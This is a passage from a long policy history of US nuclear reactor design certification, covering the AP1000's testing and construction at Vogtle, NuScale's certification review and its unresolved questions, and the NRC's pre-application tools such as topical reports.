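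No company ever built an AP600, so the final check took place on its successor. The AP1000 uses the same basic cooling system but produces nearly twice as much power, and the evidence from the AP600 did not automatically apply to it. In an early assessment, NRC reviewers found that one Westinghouse program overestimated how well a heat exchanger would work at high rates of heat transfer. The error mattered more for the AP1000 because Westinghouse predicted higher rates for it than for the AP600. For more tests, described in an NRC report, researchers modified the Oregon facility to represent the new design more accurately.

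One public comment on the AP1000 concerned a large valve that an explosive charge opens to release pressure. The commenter alleged that the NRC had decided not to require a prototype of the valve because it was in a hurry. The NRC denied this and replied that the manufacturer would design, build and test the valves to an established engineering code, and that more than one kind of control system could trigger them. The staff had also estimated that if the valves were ten times more likely to fail than Westinghouse assumed, the chance of core damage would triple, but only to about 6 in 10 million per year.

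That calculation is reassuring about the consequences of a less reliable valve, but only a physical test could show whether a manufacturer could make the valve work as planned.

At Vogtle in Georgia, the first AP1000 plant in the United States, the ITAAC for emergency cooling included draining water from the tanks toward the reactor. Engineers used the measured flow to calculate each line's resistance, which had to fall within a range set by the certified design. In August 2022 the NRC found that Unit 3, Vogtle's first AP1000, had met all its acceptance criteria. The drain test could show that the pipes and tanks matched the safety analysis, but the evidence that the design would cool the core in a real accident still came from the scaled-down models and the computer programs.

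### The first four certifications

In May 1997, the NRC announced that General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor (ABWR) was the first design to pass (NRC, 1997). The System 80+ followed nine days later.

| Design | Application | Staff design approval | Certification | Total time | Built in the US? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABWR | March 1989 | July 1994 | May 1997 | 8.1 years | No |
| System 80+ | March 1989 | July 1994 | May 1997 | 8.1 years | No |
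| AP600 | June 1992 | September 1998 | December 1999 | 7.5 years | No |
| AP1000 | March 2002 | September 2004 | January 2006 | 3.8 years | Yes |

The table slightly understates how long the ABWR review took, because it counts only from the last piece of General Electric's application. The company had been submitting the application in pieces since September 1987, according to the NRC's *Issued Design Certification* page.

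Both 1989 applications arrived shortly before the NRC adopted Part 52, so the agency worked out the procedure while reviewing the designs. After the staff approved the designs, the NRC and the industry spent nearly three more years on the regulations, partly arguing about finality. The AP600 regulation copied most of what those regulations said and took about 15 months.

The AP1000 is the best evidence that earlier approvals can save time. The staff review took about two and a half years, compared with more than six for the AP600. One commenter complained that the NRC had cut corners to meet an accelerated schedule. The NRC replied that the review was shorter because the two designs were so similar. That explanation is plausible, but if it is right, the AP1000's review time is of little use for predicting how long an unfamiliar design would take.

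Certification did not guarantee that anyone would build a design. When the NRC certified the AP600, nobody had applied for a license to build one, according to an NRC press release. The certifications for the AP600 and System 80+ later expired because nobody applied in time to renew them. Tokyo Electric Power built two reactors similar to the US version of the ABWR at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in Japan, according to the NRC, but no American company has built one. Only the AP1000 has gone into operation in the United States, with two reactors at Vogtle (Dalton, 2026, *US NRC Approves Exemption Request For Westinghouse AP1000 Design Certification*).

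In 1989 the Union of Concerned Scientists also predicted that companies would seek approval for familiar designs to avoid building prototypes, and the record partly bears this out. The NRC's *Design Certification Applications for New Reactors* page lists seven certified designs, all of them light-water reactors. Several use passive safety features that earlier plants lacked, so the process did not discourage every kind of innovation. No gas-cooled or sodium-cooled design is on the list. The cost of proving their safety may be one reason, but others may be the loss of federal funding that ended work on PRISM and the MHTGR, and the small number of American companies ordering any reactors.

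## What certification did and did not settle for the AP1000 and NuScale, 2006 to 2026

The AP1000 and NuScale's small reactor, the NRC's most recently certified design, both passed long technical reviews. But each designer changed its reactor before a customer was ready to build it and needed further NRC approval.

### Five years of changes to the AP1000

Westinghouse received certification for the AP1000 in January 2006. It sent the NRC a revised design in May 2007, according to *Design Certification of Large Light Water Reactors in the U.S.* (Bradford, 2018), a set of slides by an NRC licensing official. Three more revisions followed, and the Commission certified the last on December 30, 2011. The amendment took more than four and a half years, longer than the original certification.

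Westinghouse made some of these changes for its customers. The 2006 certification covered only sites on hard rock, for example, while Vogtle stands on deep soil. The company also supplied details it had postponed in 2006 and strengthened the plant against a large aircraft crash. Several utilities had already applied to build AP1000s, so approving the changes once would avoid repeating the review at each site. The Federal Register notice (2011) lists greater standardization among the legal grounds for the amendment.

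The hardest dispute was over the shield building, the thick outer structure around the steel containment vessel. It has to survive earthquakes and tornadoes while supporting a large tank of cooling water on its roof. Westinghouse replaced much of the original reinforced concrete with steel plates filled with concrete, which crews could assemble from factory-made sections. According to Bradford, the company did not at first show that some parts of the new structure could withstand the required loads. The NRC staff asked Westinghouse to modify the design and provide test results.

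Westinghouse did so, and most of the reviewers were satisfied. John Ma, an NRC structural engineer, formally dissented, arguing that much of the wall was too brittle and could shatter under extreme stress instead of bending. His colleagues answered that the brittle sections were in places where the stress would stay low, and the ACRS supported approval. The review had caught a serious weakness while Westinghouse could still correct it on paper, but five years after the design had supposedly become standard.

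The owners of Vogtle and of V.C. Summer, a plant in South Carolina, applied in March 2008 for combined licenses to build reactors whose design the NRC was still reviewing. Part 52 allows this, but according to Bradford, the most efficient order is to apply for a license after the design is certified.

The Commission approved Vogtle's license in February 2012 by four votes to one, eleven months after the Fukushima accident. Chairman Gregory Jaczko dissented because he wanted a binding commitment that the owners would make any safety changes arising from Fukushima before the reactors started operating. The majority thought the NRC could order such changes later, as it soon did for existing and new plants. The Commission approved V.C. Summer's license in March.

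### Building before the drawings were ready

Even a certified design leaves out much of what construction crews need, such as drawings of individual pipe supports, cable trays and reinforcing bars. Westinghouse had not finished these drawings when crews poured the first reactor foundations at both plants in March 2013.

Two years later, V.C. Summer's owners brought in the engineering company Bechtel to assess the project. Bechtel's team reported that the detailed engineering was still incomplete. Crews often could not build what the existing drawings showed, so they had to wait for changes.

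When a change departed from a protected part of the certified design, the owner also needed the NRC's permission. In 2012, before Vogtle's first foundation was in place, NRC inspectors found that some reinforcing steel did not match the approved design. The owner corrected part of the work and sought license amendments for the rest, which delayed the concrete for months.

The NRC approved nearly 200 license amendments during the construction and startup of Vogtle's two reactors, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Renews Westinghouse AP1000 Design Certification Through 2066* (2026). The NRC said in an April 2026 release that many of the changes departed from the certified design. The agency had to devise a procedure that let crews keep building while its staff reviewed a proposed amendment. Bradford calls this one of the lessons of Part 52.

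Some changes corrected mistakes in the certified design itself. After the 2011 certification, Westinghouse found that it had overestimated how much of the water condensing inside the containment vessel would return to the cooling system, and it had to improve the drainage. Bradford reports that several design errors were found after certification, and the NRC was still working with Westinghouse on corrections in 2018.

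### What caused the delays and costs

Vogtle's owners had expected their two reactors to cost about $14 billion and start running in 2016 and 2017. The reactors cost about $35 billion and entered service in July 2023 and April 2024. Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy in March 2017, largely because of losses on Vogtle and the other American project, V.C. Summer. Summer's owners abandoned their reactors four months later, after spending about $9 billion.

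Certification contributed to the delays at Vogtle. Owners had to document departures from an approved design that the builders were still working out, and the foundation dispute directly stopped work. NRC approval may also have made the AP1000 look closer to ready than it was, although the agency had not certified that crews could build from the drawings.

But most of the known problems came from how the companies ran the projects. A factory in Louisiana delivered large steel sections late and with defects. At V.C. Summer, Bechtel's team also criticized unrealistic schedules, strained relations between the contractors, and weak oversight by the owners. At Vogtle Unit 3, crews had to redo electrical work after finding that they had installed some safety cables incorrectly.

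China's experience also suggests that NRC procedures were not the main cause of the delays. Chinese companies started building four AP1000s in 2009 under a different regulator, and these were also several years late, partly because the main coolant pumps needed redesign. The companies did not have to send each change through the NRC's amendment process, but they were building the same unfinished design.

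### An update that the NRC withdrew

Later buyers could avoid some of this trouble if the certification described the reactor that Vogtle's owners built. In 2021 the NRC (2021) updated the AP1000 certification with changes from Westinghouse and extended it by five years. The general move to 40-year terms in 2025 extended it through 2046. In 2026 Westinghouse asked for another 40 years and for approval of Revision 20, a new version of the design documents that includes the changes made at Vogtle.

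Westinghouse was applying to renew the AP1000's certification long before it would expire, so it needed an exemption from the renewal rules. The NRC granted one in July, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC exempts Westinghouse from design certification renewal rule* (2026). The staff allowed about four months for the technical review. In an NRC release, Jeremy Bowen, who leads the agency's Office of Advanced Reactors, called the project the first certification update "based on actual construction experience."

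The NRC announced the renewal on October 14, but it never took full effect. The agency withdrew the rule on December 4 after receiving an adverse comment on a companion proposal, according to EconoTimes' *US nuclear regulator withdraws AP1000 certification renewal rule* (2026). When federal agencies expect little opposition, they can publish a final rule together with a matching proposal, then withdraw the final rule if someone raises a significant objection. The NRC can still answer the comment and adopt the update. For now, the older certification remains valid, without Revision 20.

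### NuScale's long preparation

NuScale's reactor grew out of work at Oregon State University in the early 2000s. Each module is a small light-water reactor inside its own steel containment vessel, and up to 12 modules sit in one large pool. Water circulates through each reactor because hot water rises and cooler water sinks, and in an accident the pool absorbs the heat. NuScale claimed that the plant could stay safe without emergency generators or pumps to inject water.

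The company spent more than eight years and $12 million in NRC fees on pre-application engagement, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Industry Issues Guidelines for Advanced Reactor Regulatory Interactions*. The institute thought these talks had been less effective than they should have been, especially for a reactor based on familiar technology.

The NRC staff's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022) is more positive about the early talks, which it says familiarized the staff with the design and settled some important questions. In 2012, for example, NuScale gave the staff an analysis of where its design departed from the usual ways of meeting NRC rules. In 2015 it proposed that six licensed operators could run all 12 modules from one control room. Existing rules did not cover such a plant, and the NRC eventually wrote NuScale's staffing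 plan into the certification.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| By 2008 | Pre-application engagement begins |
| December 31, 2016 | NuScale applies for certification of a 50-megawatt module |
| March 2017 | The NRC accepts the application for review |
| August 2020 | The staff complete their final safety evaluation |
| July to October 2021 | The public comments on the proposed certification |
| January 2023 | The NRC publishes the final rule, effective February 21 |
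| November 2023 | The first planned NuScale plant is canceled |
| May 2025 | The staff approve a 77-megawatt version |

The technical review took 41 months from acceptance, one month less than planned. Certification came more than two years later, although the staff had already finished their safety evaluation. That wait gives a designer good reason to prefer a staff approval.

### What the reviewers found

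One danger involved boron, which NuScale dissolves in the reactor water to absorb neutrons and restrain the chain reaction. In some accidents, water boils away from the core as steam and leaves its boron behind. The steam condenses on the cold containment wall and returns as water with very little boron. If enough of this water reached the core at once, the chain reaction could restart. NuScale revised the design during the review to address this.

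Another problem involved the valves that start emergency cooling. They must open after an accident, but opening while the reactor is still at high pressure could damage the fuel. NuScale added a small blocking valve to keep each main valve shut until the pressure fell. The design NuScale showed the staff in their first meetings did not include the blocking valve, and the company had not finished testing it when it applied for certification. Tests during the review led to changes in both valves.

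NRC reviewers normally assume that one active component will fail in any accident they analyze. NuScale objected to applying this assumption to the blocking valve and asked the Commission to decide. In July 2019 the Commission told the staff not to assume that the valve would fail to close, citing the low overall risk. The staff still had to decide whether the evidence showed that the valve would work.

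The staff also let NuScale depart from older rules where it had another way to keep the reactor safe. For example, if one control rod stuck late in the fuel cycle, the reactor could start producing power again after a shutdown, which conflicted with a basic NRC requirement. The staff independently checked NuScale's calculations and found that power would remain below 10 percent, which the cooling system could handle. They then granted one of the design's 17 exemptions.

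### Three questions left for the first customer

The NRC (2023) excluded three matters from the final certification. A company seeking to build the plant would have to resolve them, and opponents could contest them when it applied.

The simplest issue concerned the shielding wall between the reactor modules and a nearby steam pipe area. NuScale had calculated radiation levels as if the wall were solid, but large pipes and ventilation ducts would pass through it. Without knowing how NuScale would shield the openings, the staff could not confirm that workers would stay within the dose limits.

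Another gap involved a system that draws gas out of the containment vessel after a severe accident to check whether it could burn. The equipment might leak radioactive gas, and someone might have to close a valve by hand near the leak. NuScale had not calculated how much radiation that person would receive. The staff also did not have enough information to tell whether a leak could affect the control room or people outside the plant.

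The most serious question was whether unstable flow could damage the steam generators. In NuScale's design, hot reactor water flows around long coiled tubes and boils separate water inside them. A small drop in the flow entering a tube lets the water boil sooner. This changes the pressure along the tube, which changes the flow again after a short delay. Under some conditions the flow repeatedly rises and falls, and may reverse. Engineers call these swings density wave oscillations.

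NuScale put a flow restrictor at the entrance to each tube to control oscillations. In an earlier version of its application, the company wrote that the restrictors would prevent the oscillations. It later wrote that the restrictors would reduce the oscillations to acceptable limits, and finally that they would reduce the potential for oscillations. The NRC staff had relied on the earlier statements in parts of their evaluation, and noticed the inconsistency only after issuing an advanced version of the evaluation.

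By then NuScale had tested the restrictors only with steady forward flow. It had also not shown that its main computer program could predict the oscillations or the stress they would put on the tubes. Pieces of a broken restrictor could damage several tubes at once. That could disrupt the flow of reactor water and interfere with emergency cooling, and NuScale had not analyzed such an accident.

The NRC argued that each question was narrow enough to leave for later. It expected a license applicant to be able to supply the missing information without affecting safety or the standard design. This was probably true of the wall, where better shielding could solve the problem locally. The assumption was riskier for the steam generators, because the applicant would have to prove that a basic component of every module could survive.

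In *Questions for NuScale VOYGR Reactor Certification*, a report for the Environmental Working Group, Makhijani and Ramana (2023) expected unresolved safety questions to delay NuScale further. They concluded that a boom in small reactors was a long way off, since even the American design furthest along in certification still had such questions.

### The argument over how much to finish first

NuScale thought the NRC had asked for too much. In a letter to the agency, *Lessons-Learned from the Design Certification Review of the NuScale Power, LLC*, the company's vice president for regulatory affairs, Bergman (2021), called the review a success but questioned whether anyone could repeat it. He counted more than a quarter of a million review hours, about two million pages of documents and some 40 ACRS meetings. Developing and reviewing the application had cost more than half a billion dollars.

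More of that money went to the engineering and testing behind the application than to the NRC. Even at the agency's current full rate of $337 an hour, 250,000 hours would come to about $84 million. Some of the engineering and testing would have been necessary under any careful regulator, though NRC demands could also have made it more expensive.

Bergman objected to leaving the shielding and the gas monitoring out of the certification. NuScale had described general methods for shielding the openings, as Westinghouse had for the AP1000, and wanted to settle the details once it knew where the pipes would run. He complained that the company learned the staff's final position on gas monitoring only when it appeared in the safety evaluation and the proposed rule. He also argued that the accident in question had a less than 3 in 10 billion chance of happening per year.

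Bergman has a reasonable case on the shielding, given the precedent. His argument about the gas system depends on how far the NRC should trust a very small calculated probability for a reactor that nobody has operated. Such a calculation can miss a failure that the analysts did not think of. Still, a regulator that ignores probabilities can spend years on events that add almost nothing to the overall risk.

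He proposed that a neutral decision maker hear disputes within 60 days. He also wanted the NRC to accept less detail and rely more on engineering codes, quality checks and inspections during construction. The staff rejected a new appeals process because companies could already take disagreements to senior managers or the Commission. NuScale had done that over the blocking valve, but the decision took about seven months.

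The staff put more of the blame on an unfinished design. According to the NRC's lessons-learned report, NuScale had not completed its piping design when it applied, or begun some of the required analysis. The company did this work while the staff reviewed the rest. The staff tracked 29 "highly challenging issues," some of which arose because the design or its supporting evidence was incomplete. The staff also had to review some areas again after late changes.

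The staff also criticized their own work. Separate teams had reviewed different parts of the reactor, and some did not know how much their part mattered to its overall safety. The agency gave NuScale a schedule but no estimate of staff time, and the review took more staff time than the agency had estimated internally. Some of the staff's early questions to the company lacked a clear safety purpose. The staff recommended a smaller team with expertise across several fields, which would start work in the pre-application period. They also recommended that applicants list everything still unfinished when they apply.

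The AP1000's history partly supports the staff's concern about incomplete designs. At Vogtle and V.C. Summer, design details left for later became very expensive once crews were waiting to build. But many of those details had little to do with safety, and a company can finish its construction drawings without submitting every one for approval. Requiring the NRC to review all the details would have made certification even slower.

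### A larger reactor and a canceled plant

By the time the NRC certified the 50-megawatt module, NuScale was planning to sell a 77-megawatt version instead. Getting more power from each module was expected to make electricity cheaper, but the safety systems would also have to remove more heat, so NuScale needed a new approval.

NuScale chose a standard design approval from the staff instead of another certification. In a readiness assessment, the NRC (2022) found that several chapters of the draft application were incomplete or did not yet describe the new design. NuScale applied at the start of 2023, the agency accepted the application for review that July, and the staff approved the design in May 2025.

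This review took less than two years from acceptance, compared with 41 months for the first version. As with the AP600 and AP1000, the staff could build on earlier work. Some of what they had learned also led to physical changes. The larger reactor has an extra supply of boron in its containment vessel, which dissolves into the water during an accident.

The approval came too late for NuScale's first planned customer. The Carbon Free Power Project would have built six of the larger modules at Idaho National Laboratory to supply towns and cities in Utah and nearby states. Nuclear News' *DOE-NE's handling of failed CFPP* (2026) puts its estimated total cost at $8.03 billion, of which the Department of Energy had agreed to pay $1.36 billion. Rising costs pushed the expected price of power from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour, and too few utilities were willing to buy it. NuScale and its customer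 canceled the plant in November 2023.

The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Department of Energy’s Oversight* (2026) examines the project's failure. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the auditors found that the department had spent about $183 million without achieving the project's main goal. They blamed a lack of buyers and said the department's poor management might have contributed. The department called their assessment flawed and too critical.

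### Whether the reviews were worth it

NuScale is a particularly strong example for critics of slow licensing. The Breakthrough Institute's *Lessons from NuScale's Design Certification Process* points out that the reactor required a 12,000-page application and years of review, even though it is a smaller, simpler version of a type the NRC has regulated for decades. The institute expects designs that use unfamiliar coolants to fit the process even less well. NuScale's certification also covered a version that its first customer did not want, so much of the benefit of early approval was lost before anyone could use it.

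Defenders of the NRC's review have a good answer in the same history. Reviewers identified a weak shield building, an untested emergency valve and possible damage to steam generators before anyone had built the parts. In a finished plant, these faults could have cost far more to correct, or harmed people if nobody had noticed them. The cancellation in Idaho had a clear commercial cause, and the NRC was not responsible for unrealistic schedules in Georgia and South Carolina. One public comment on the NuScale rule, as summarized by the NRC, praised the review as clear and well communicated.

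Defenders of certification have the stronger evidence on safety, but critics have a fair complaint about how long it took. The faults that engineers had already found make it no easier to justify spending 29 months turning a finished safety evaluation into a regulation. Faster rulemaking alone, though, would not have produced many more plants. By 2018 the NRC had issued combined licenses for 14 reactors, ten of them AP1000s. Companies finished two, abandoned two during construction, and never started the other ten. Natural gas had become cheap, electricity demand had grown slowly, and investors had seen at Vogtle how much a certified reactor could still cost. Eight of the 14 reactors still have licenses, including the two now running at Vogtle, according to the NRC's *Combined License Holders for New Reactors*.

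## How designers engage the NRC before applying, 2016 to 2023

Few start-ups with an unfamiliar reactor could spend more than half a billion dollars, as NuScale did, before getting a formal decision on the whole design. From 2016, reformers, Congress and the NRC staff tried to build on the agency's long-standing invitation to designers to talk with it early. They wanted designers to get firm answers to some questions before paying for a complete design.

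### The case for smaller decisions

Writing for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, Finan (2016) argued in *Enabling Nuclear Innovation* that bringing a new type of reactor to market can take a decade or more and cost billions of dollars. Investors usually supply that much money in stages. The first backers risk a small amount, and more cautious ones put in larger sums once the project looks less likely to fail.

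A reactor developer risks failing to get a license, on top of the usual risks that the technology will not work or that nobody will buy it. In 2016 there was little evidence that the NRC could license a reactor cooled by something other than water quickly enough for private investors. Finan thought Part 52 worked well for a company with a finished design and a customer. But a designer at an earlier stage had to pay for most of the engineering before learning whether the NRC would accept the design.

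Finan compared this with drug development, in which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees three phases of human trials. Her figures put a drug's market value at $10 million to $50 million during its first human trials and $200 million to $400 million during its final trials, so a company can raise more money as its drug advances. The figures came from Ray Rothrock, a venture capitalist who also helped fund her report.

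The comparison with clinical trials supports reviewing designs in stages, but it overstates what a nuclear regulator can offer. A clinical trial produces new evidence that a drug works. If the NRC approves a designer's method of calculating temperatures, investors learn that one obstacle to a license is gone, but not that the reactor will run reliably or sell its power at a profit. Finan acknowledged that a weak market for new plants and a shortage of test facilities also held reactors back.

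She proposed four tools, all of which the NRC could use without a new law:

- a licensing project plan, in which the designer and the NRC would agree on milestones, documents and review budgets, and which they would update as the project advanced
- topical reports, timed to match the designer's own development and fundraising
- standard design approvals covering only a major portion of a reactor, such as the part that investors doubted most
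- an optional statement of licensing feasibility, a short early judgment on whether a concept was consistent with NRC requirements

Finan took the idea for the plan from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which draws up a similar document with aircraft manufacturers. She took the idea for the feasibility statement from Canada.

### What Britain and Canada offered

The NRC already held early talks with designers, but they did not end in any formal statement about whether the agency was likely to license the design. The Canadian and British regulators both offered reviews that did. Finan described them as they stood in 2016:

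| Stage | Time or effort | What the regulator examined |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, phase 1 | About 5,000 staff hours over a year | Whether the designer understood Canadian requirements and intended to meet them |
| Canada, phase 2 | About 10,000 staff hours over 18 to 24 months | Whether the design faced any fundamental barrier to a license |
| Canada, phase 3 | Varied | Selected topics in more depth |
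| Britain, step 2 | 6 to 8 months | The main safety and security claims |
| Britain, step 3 | 12 months | The arguments behind those claims |
| Britain, step 4 | 28 months | The detailed evidence |

In Canada, a designer could start once it had a conceptual design and had made progress on the preliminary engineering. In the first phase, the designer chose which of 19 possible topics to submit. If the second phase went well, the regulator stated that it had found "no fundamental barriers to licensing" the design. It gave the full report only to the designer and published a summary.

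Britain's generic design assessment began with the designer preparing its documents. The regulator published an update after each later step, and a design with a serious problem could not move to the next step. A successful designer received a confirmation that lasted up to ten years. The regulator would also agree to cap its charges.

Neither process replaced a license. The first two Canadian phases together took about 15,000 staff hours, compared with more than 250,000 for NuScale's certification. Investors therefore got an early assessment with a small fraction of the effort, but the regulator had examined only a sample of the design and could still find a serious fault later.

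Britain has since added a lighter set of options before the generic design assessment. According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), a designer must begin with one day of meetings and can then hold technical discussions. It can also request a preliminary design review based on up to six submissions. At the end, regulators say how confident they are that the design could meet their expectations. Last Energy, which is developing a small water-cooled reactor, completed one of these reviews between February and June 2025. It chose to submit its organizational plans, safety analysis, and approach to the environment and decommissioning.

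### How the idea became law

Congress took up staged review in the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act (NEIMA), which became law in January 2019. The Act required the NRC to develop strategies for using topical reports, standard design approvals and other mechanisms "as tools to introduce stages into" advanced reactor licensing. Finan had used almost the same words three years earlier. The NRC also had to find ways to prevent delays when applicants change their applications, and to improve how it set and met review milestones. The Act also required the new technology-neutral rules that became Part 53.

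A designer could ask the NRC for more decisions before applying, but each decision would bind the same people as before. Congress did not create a new kind of early approval or give existing ones more legal force.

### What each tool commits the NRC to

The regulatory engagement plan closely resembles Finan's licensing project plan. The Nuclear Energy Institute published NEI 18-06, the standard guide to writing a regulatory engagement plan, in 2018, with help from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance and comments from the NRC. A working draft of the guide, *Industry Guideline for Development of a Regulatory Engagement Plan* (2018), suggests that the designer describe its technology, its unusual features, the type of license it wants and any NRC policies it expects to challenge. It also suggests pairing company managers with NRC managers of similar rank, so that both sides know where to take a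 dispute. The plan is voluntary and is not part of an application.

On its *Regulatory Engagement Plan* page, the NRC "highly encourages" designers to submit one, mainly because it helps the agency assign staff. But the plan does not oblige the agency to meet the designer's dates. Finan had wanted something closer to a joint agreement that included review budgets.

Holtec's *SMR-300 Regulatory Engagement Plan* (2023) is a typical example. Holtec was preparing to apply for a construction permit for a small light-water reactor, and had revised the plan seven times since the first version in 2022. The plan lists each subject the company wanted to discuss, from fire protection to the number of operators in the control room. The first 25 entries run from July 2022 to March 2023. Twenty were public meetings, and the others were informal discussions and a phone call.

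These meetings do not commit the NRC to anything either. They let staff learn about the design and warn the designer about likely problems.

A designer who submits a white paper gets a more considered response. The staff usually send draft comments, discuss them with the designer at a public meeting and then issue a final version. The NRC's *Pre-Application White Papers and Technical Reports* page puts a typical review at three to four months and 100 to 150 staff hours. At the NRC's full hourly rate for 2026, those hours would cost about $34,000 to $51,000. The designer cannot later cite the comments as approval.

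In a pre-application audit, NRC staff examine records that the designer has not formally submitted, such as the calculations behind an estimate of accident risk. The staff can then point out errors and missing work while the designer still has time to respond, but the audit does not result in any approval.

A topical report, by contrast, leads to a conclusion that the staff agree to stand by. According to the NRC's *Pre-Application Topical Reports* page, reviewers must be able to judge the subject separately from the rest of an application, and the information must be complete. The designer should meet the staff three to six months before submitting the report. If the staff approve it and a later application meets all the limitations and conditions of the approval, they will not review the subject again.

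Finan estimated that a designer would wait about eight months for the staff's first detailed questions, 14 months for a draft safety evaluation and 20 to 24 months for final approval. Under the NRC's *Topical Report Process* (2022), the expected time now depends on how complex the report is.

The approval binds the staff and the designer, but not the Commission or the judges at a hearing. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents companies that want quicker reviews, also complained in *Industry Finds NRC’s New Reactor Reviews Inefficient* that the agency reassessed matters it had already approved. Some reassessments may have been justified, but if the practice was common, designers could rely on early approvals less than the NRC's policy suggested.

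The readiness assessment comes last. The staff look for gaps in the draft application and for major issues that nobody has raised. The NRC tells its staff that the assessment is not part of the formal completeness check and does not determine whether the agency will accept the application. A designer can therefore fix every gap the staff identify and still have its application rejected as incomplete.

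### The staff's offer of May 2021

NRC staff eventually offered designers a specific reward for using these tools. In the NRC's *Pre-application Engagement to Optimize Advanced Reactors Application Reviews* (2021), a draft paper, they asked for topical reports on seven subjects:

1. the reactor's principal design criteria
2. how the designer chooses which accidents to analyze and which equipment to treat as most important for safety
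3. how the designer will test the fuel and show that it suits this reactor
4. how the designer calculates the source term, the radioactive material that an accident could release
5. the quality assurance program, which keeps design work and test data reliable
6. a plan for protecting sensitive security information
7. the methods and computer programs used to analyze accidents, and the tests that check them

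Most of these subjects concern methods and basic principles, so a designer can settle them while much of the reactor is still unfinished. Some also affect later work. If the NRC later finds the quality assurance program inadequate, for instance, the designer may have to repeat tests run under it. The NRC must approve the security plan before it can share details of the threats the plant must withstand, and the designer needs those details to lay out the buildings. For fuel, the NRC staff wanted to approve the test plan, possibly observe some of the tests, and verify the results.

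The staff also wanted designers to use meetings, audits and white papers to raise other subjects, such as the estimate of accident risk, unusual safety features, rules they wanted to be exempt from, and policy questions for the Commission. The staff advised starting on environmental matters about two years before applying. If a project might affect an endangered species, for example, biologists may have to wait for the right season to collect data.

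In return, the staff would set a review schedule at least six months shorter than the standard one. The initial check of the application might take as little as two weeks. The staff promised to finish their safety evaluation on the shorter schedule if the designer answered questions on time, made no substantive changes after applying, and did not change the design significantly between the early reviews and the application.

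The condition that the design be stable is the hardest to meet. It makes sense for the NRC, because a method that works for one reactor may not work after the designer raises the power or changes the fuel. But designers most need early advice while they are still making those choices, and they often change their designs for commercial reasons. Holtec spent the first months of its engagement discussing the SMR-160, then replaced it with the larger SMR-300. NuScale raised the power of its module by more than half after its first review.

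Holtec thought NRC review standards for individual designs had limited value because of a "natural tension" between settling questions early and having enough detail to settle them. The same difficulty applies to the seven topical reports. The NRC staff recognized part of the problem, warning that a company seeking only a construction permit would usually have too little design detail for firm findings on some subjects.

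The offer was also not fully official, because NRC managers and lawyers had not reviewed the paper, which carried a warning that its contents might change. In December 2021 the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2021) still complained that advanced reactor licensing "takes too long," and its first recommendation was to rethink pre-application engagement.

### What the final guidance changed

The NRC published a draft for comment in May 2023 and issued a final version in April 2024, according to its *Interim Staff Guidance Associated with License Applications* page. The final version is Appendix A of DANU-ISG-2022-01, a longer guide to reviewing advanced reactor applications. The NRC kept the six-month reduction, the possible two-week check and all three conditions.

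The staff moved the security plan into its own section, which left six suggested topical reports. They also added testing of new materials to the list of subjects for early discussion, because those tests take a long time.

Other changes made the guidance more cautious. In 2021 the staff wrote that full early engagement "will enable" them to offer shorter schedules, and in 2024 that it "could enable" them to do so. They had also described questions as "resolved" before the application, and changed this to "considered." They stated explicitly that they would rely on an approved topical report only if the application was consistent with it and met its conditions. A designer that did everything the NRC asked still had good reason to expect a quicker review, but the agency had committed itself to less.

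The final version was more encouraging to companies seeking a construction permit. The staff noted that such a company could finish separate portions of its design early and ask the NRC to approve them.

### A Kairos Power report on graphite

Kairos Power, a California company, is developing a reactor cooled by molten fluoride salt. The fuel is coated particles inside pebbles that float in the salt, and graphite blocks around the core reflect escaping neutrons back into it. Neutron damage gradually makes graphite shrink and then swell, and changes its strength. Air can also corrode it at high temperatures. Kairos therefore had to show that its blocks would stay sound, and it wrote a topical report on how it would show this.

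Kairos was already preparing to seek a permit for Hermes, a small test reactor in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. According to an NRC staff paper on the project, Kairos and the staff met on January 27, 2021, to discuss what the application should contain, and again the next day to discuss the site and the environmental report. Kairos submitted Revision 1 of the graphite report on July 8 and began filing its application for Hermes in September.

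The staff completed the NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation of Graphite Material Qualification* (2023) on March 13, 2023, 20 months after Kairos submitted its topical report. By then they had been reviewing the Hermes application for more than a year. The NRC lets an application cite a topical report that is still under review, as long as the staff approve the report before the agency issues the permit. Kairos therefore didn't have to wait for the graphite review to finish, but it committed itself to an application without knowing whether the staff would accept its plans for the graphite.

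The review of a later Kairos report, on methods for designing the reactor core, took about as long. The NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation of Topical Report, “KP-FHR Core Design and Analysis Methodology”* (2025) describes the main steps. Kairos submitted the report on April 3, 2024, and the NRC began an audit that August, which let its staff question the company's engineers about the work behind the report. Kairos then revised the report, and the staff issued their final evaluation of the new version on November 25, 2025.

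An answer on one subject can take twenty months, while early engagement shortens the later application review by only six. It therefore saves time overall only if the company keeps designing while it waits and has the NRC staff review several reports at once, as Kairos did.

Kairos's reports also built on one another. The NRC staff judged the company's plans for metal parts against principal design criteria they had already approved. Kairos relied on a report by the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research group, to cover the coated fuel particles, so its own fuel report could concentrate on the pebbles. The staff noted that Kairos had listed seven limitations on its fuel method, which later reviewers can use to see where an approval stops applying.

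When the NRC staff reviewed Hermes, they checked the conditions and limitations on every topical report the application cited. They found that Kairos had met them or could reasonably leave them until it applied for an operating license. Deferring them suits a construction permit, which doesn't require a final design. It also means that a company may still be working to meet the conditions on an "approved" topical report while it builds the reactor.

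Kairos presented its early reviews as progress toward a license. Its chief executive, Mike Laufer, said in the U.S. Department of Energy's *NRC Issues Key Safety Report on Kairos Power Reactor* that the NRC's evaluation of Kairos's source term report "builds licensing certainty," although the staff had then issued only a draft evaluation. The department, which had shared the cost of developing the report's method, called the report the first of its kind that the NRC had reviewed.

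### Whether the NRC ends up reviewing its own advice

NRC staff who tell a designer how to satisfy them may later have to judge a design they helped shape. To reject an approach they accepted years earlier, they would have to admit a mistake, and by then the designer might have spent a great deal of money relying on their answer. Justice Douglas warned in 1961 that investment in a half-built plant creates momentum toward approval. Early engagement can create some of that momentum before a company applies, when opponents cannot yet demand a hearing.

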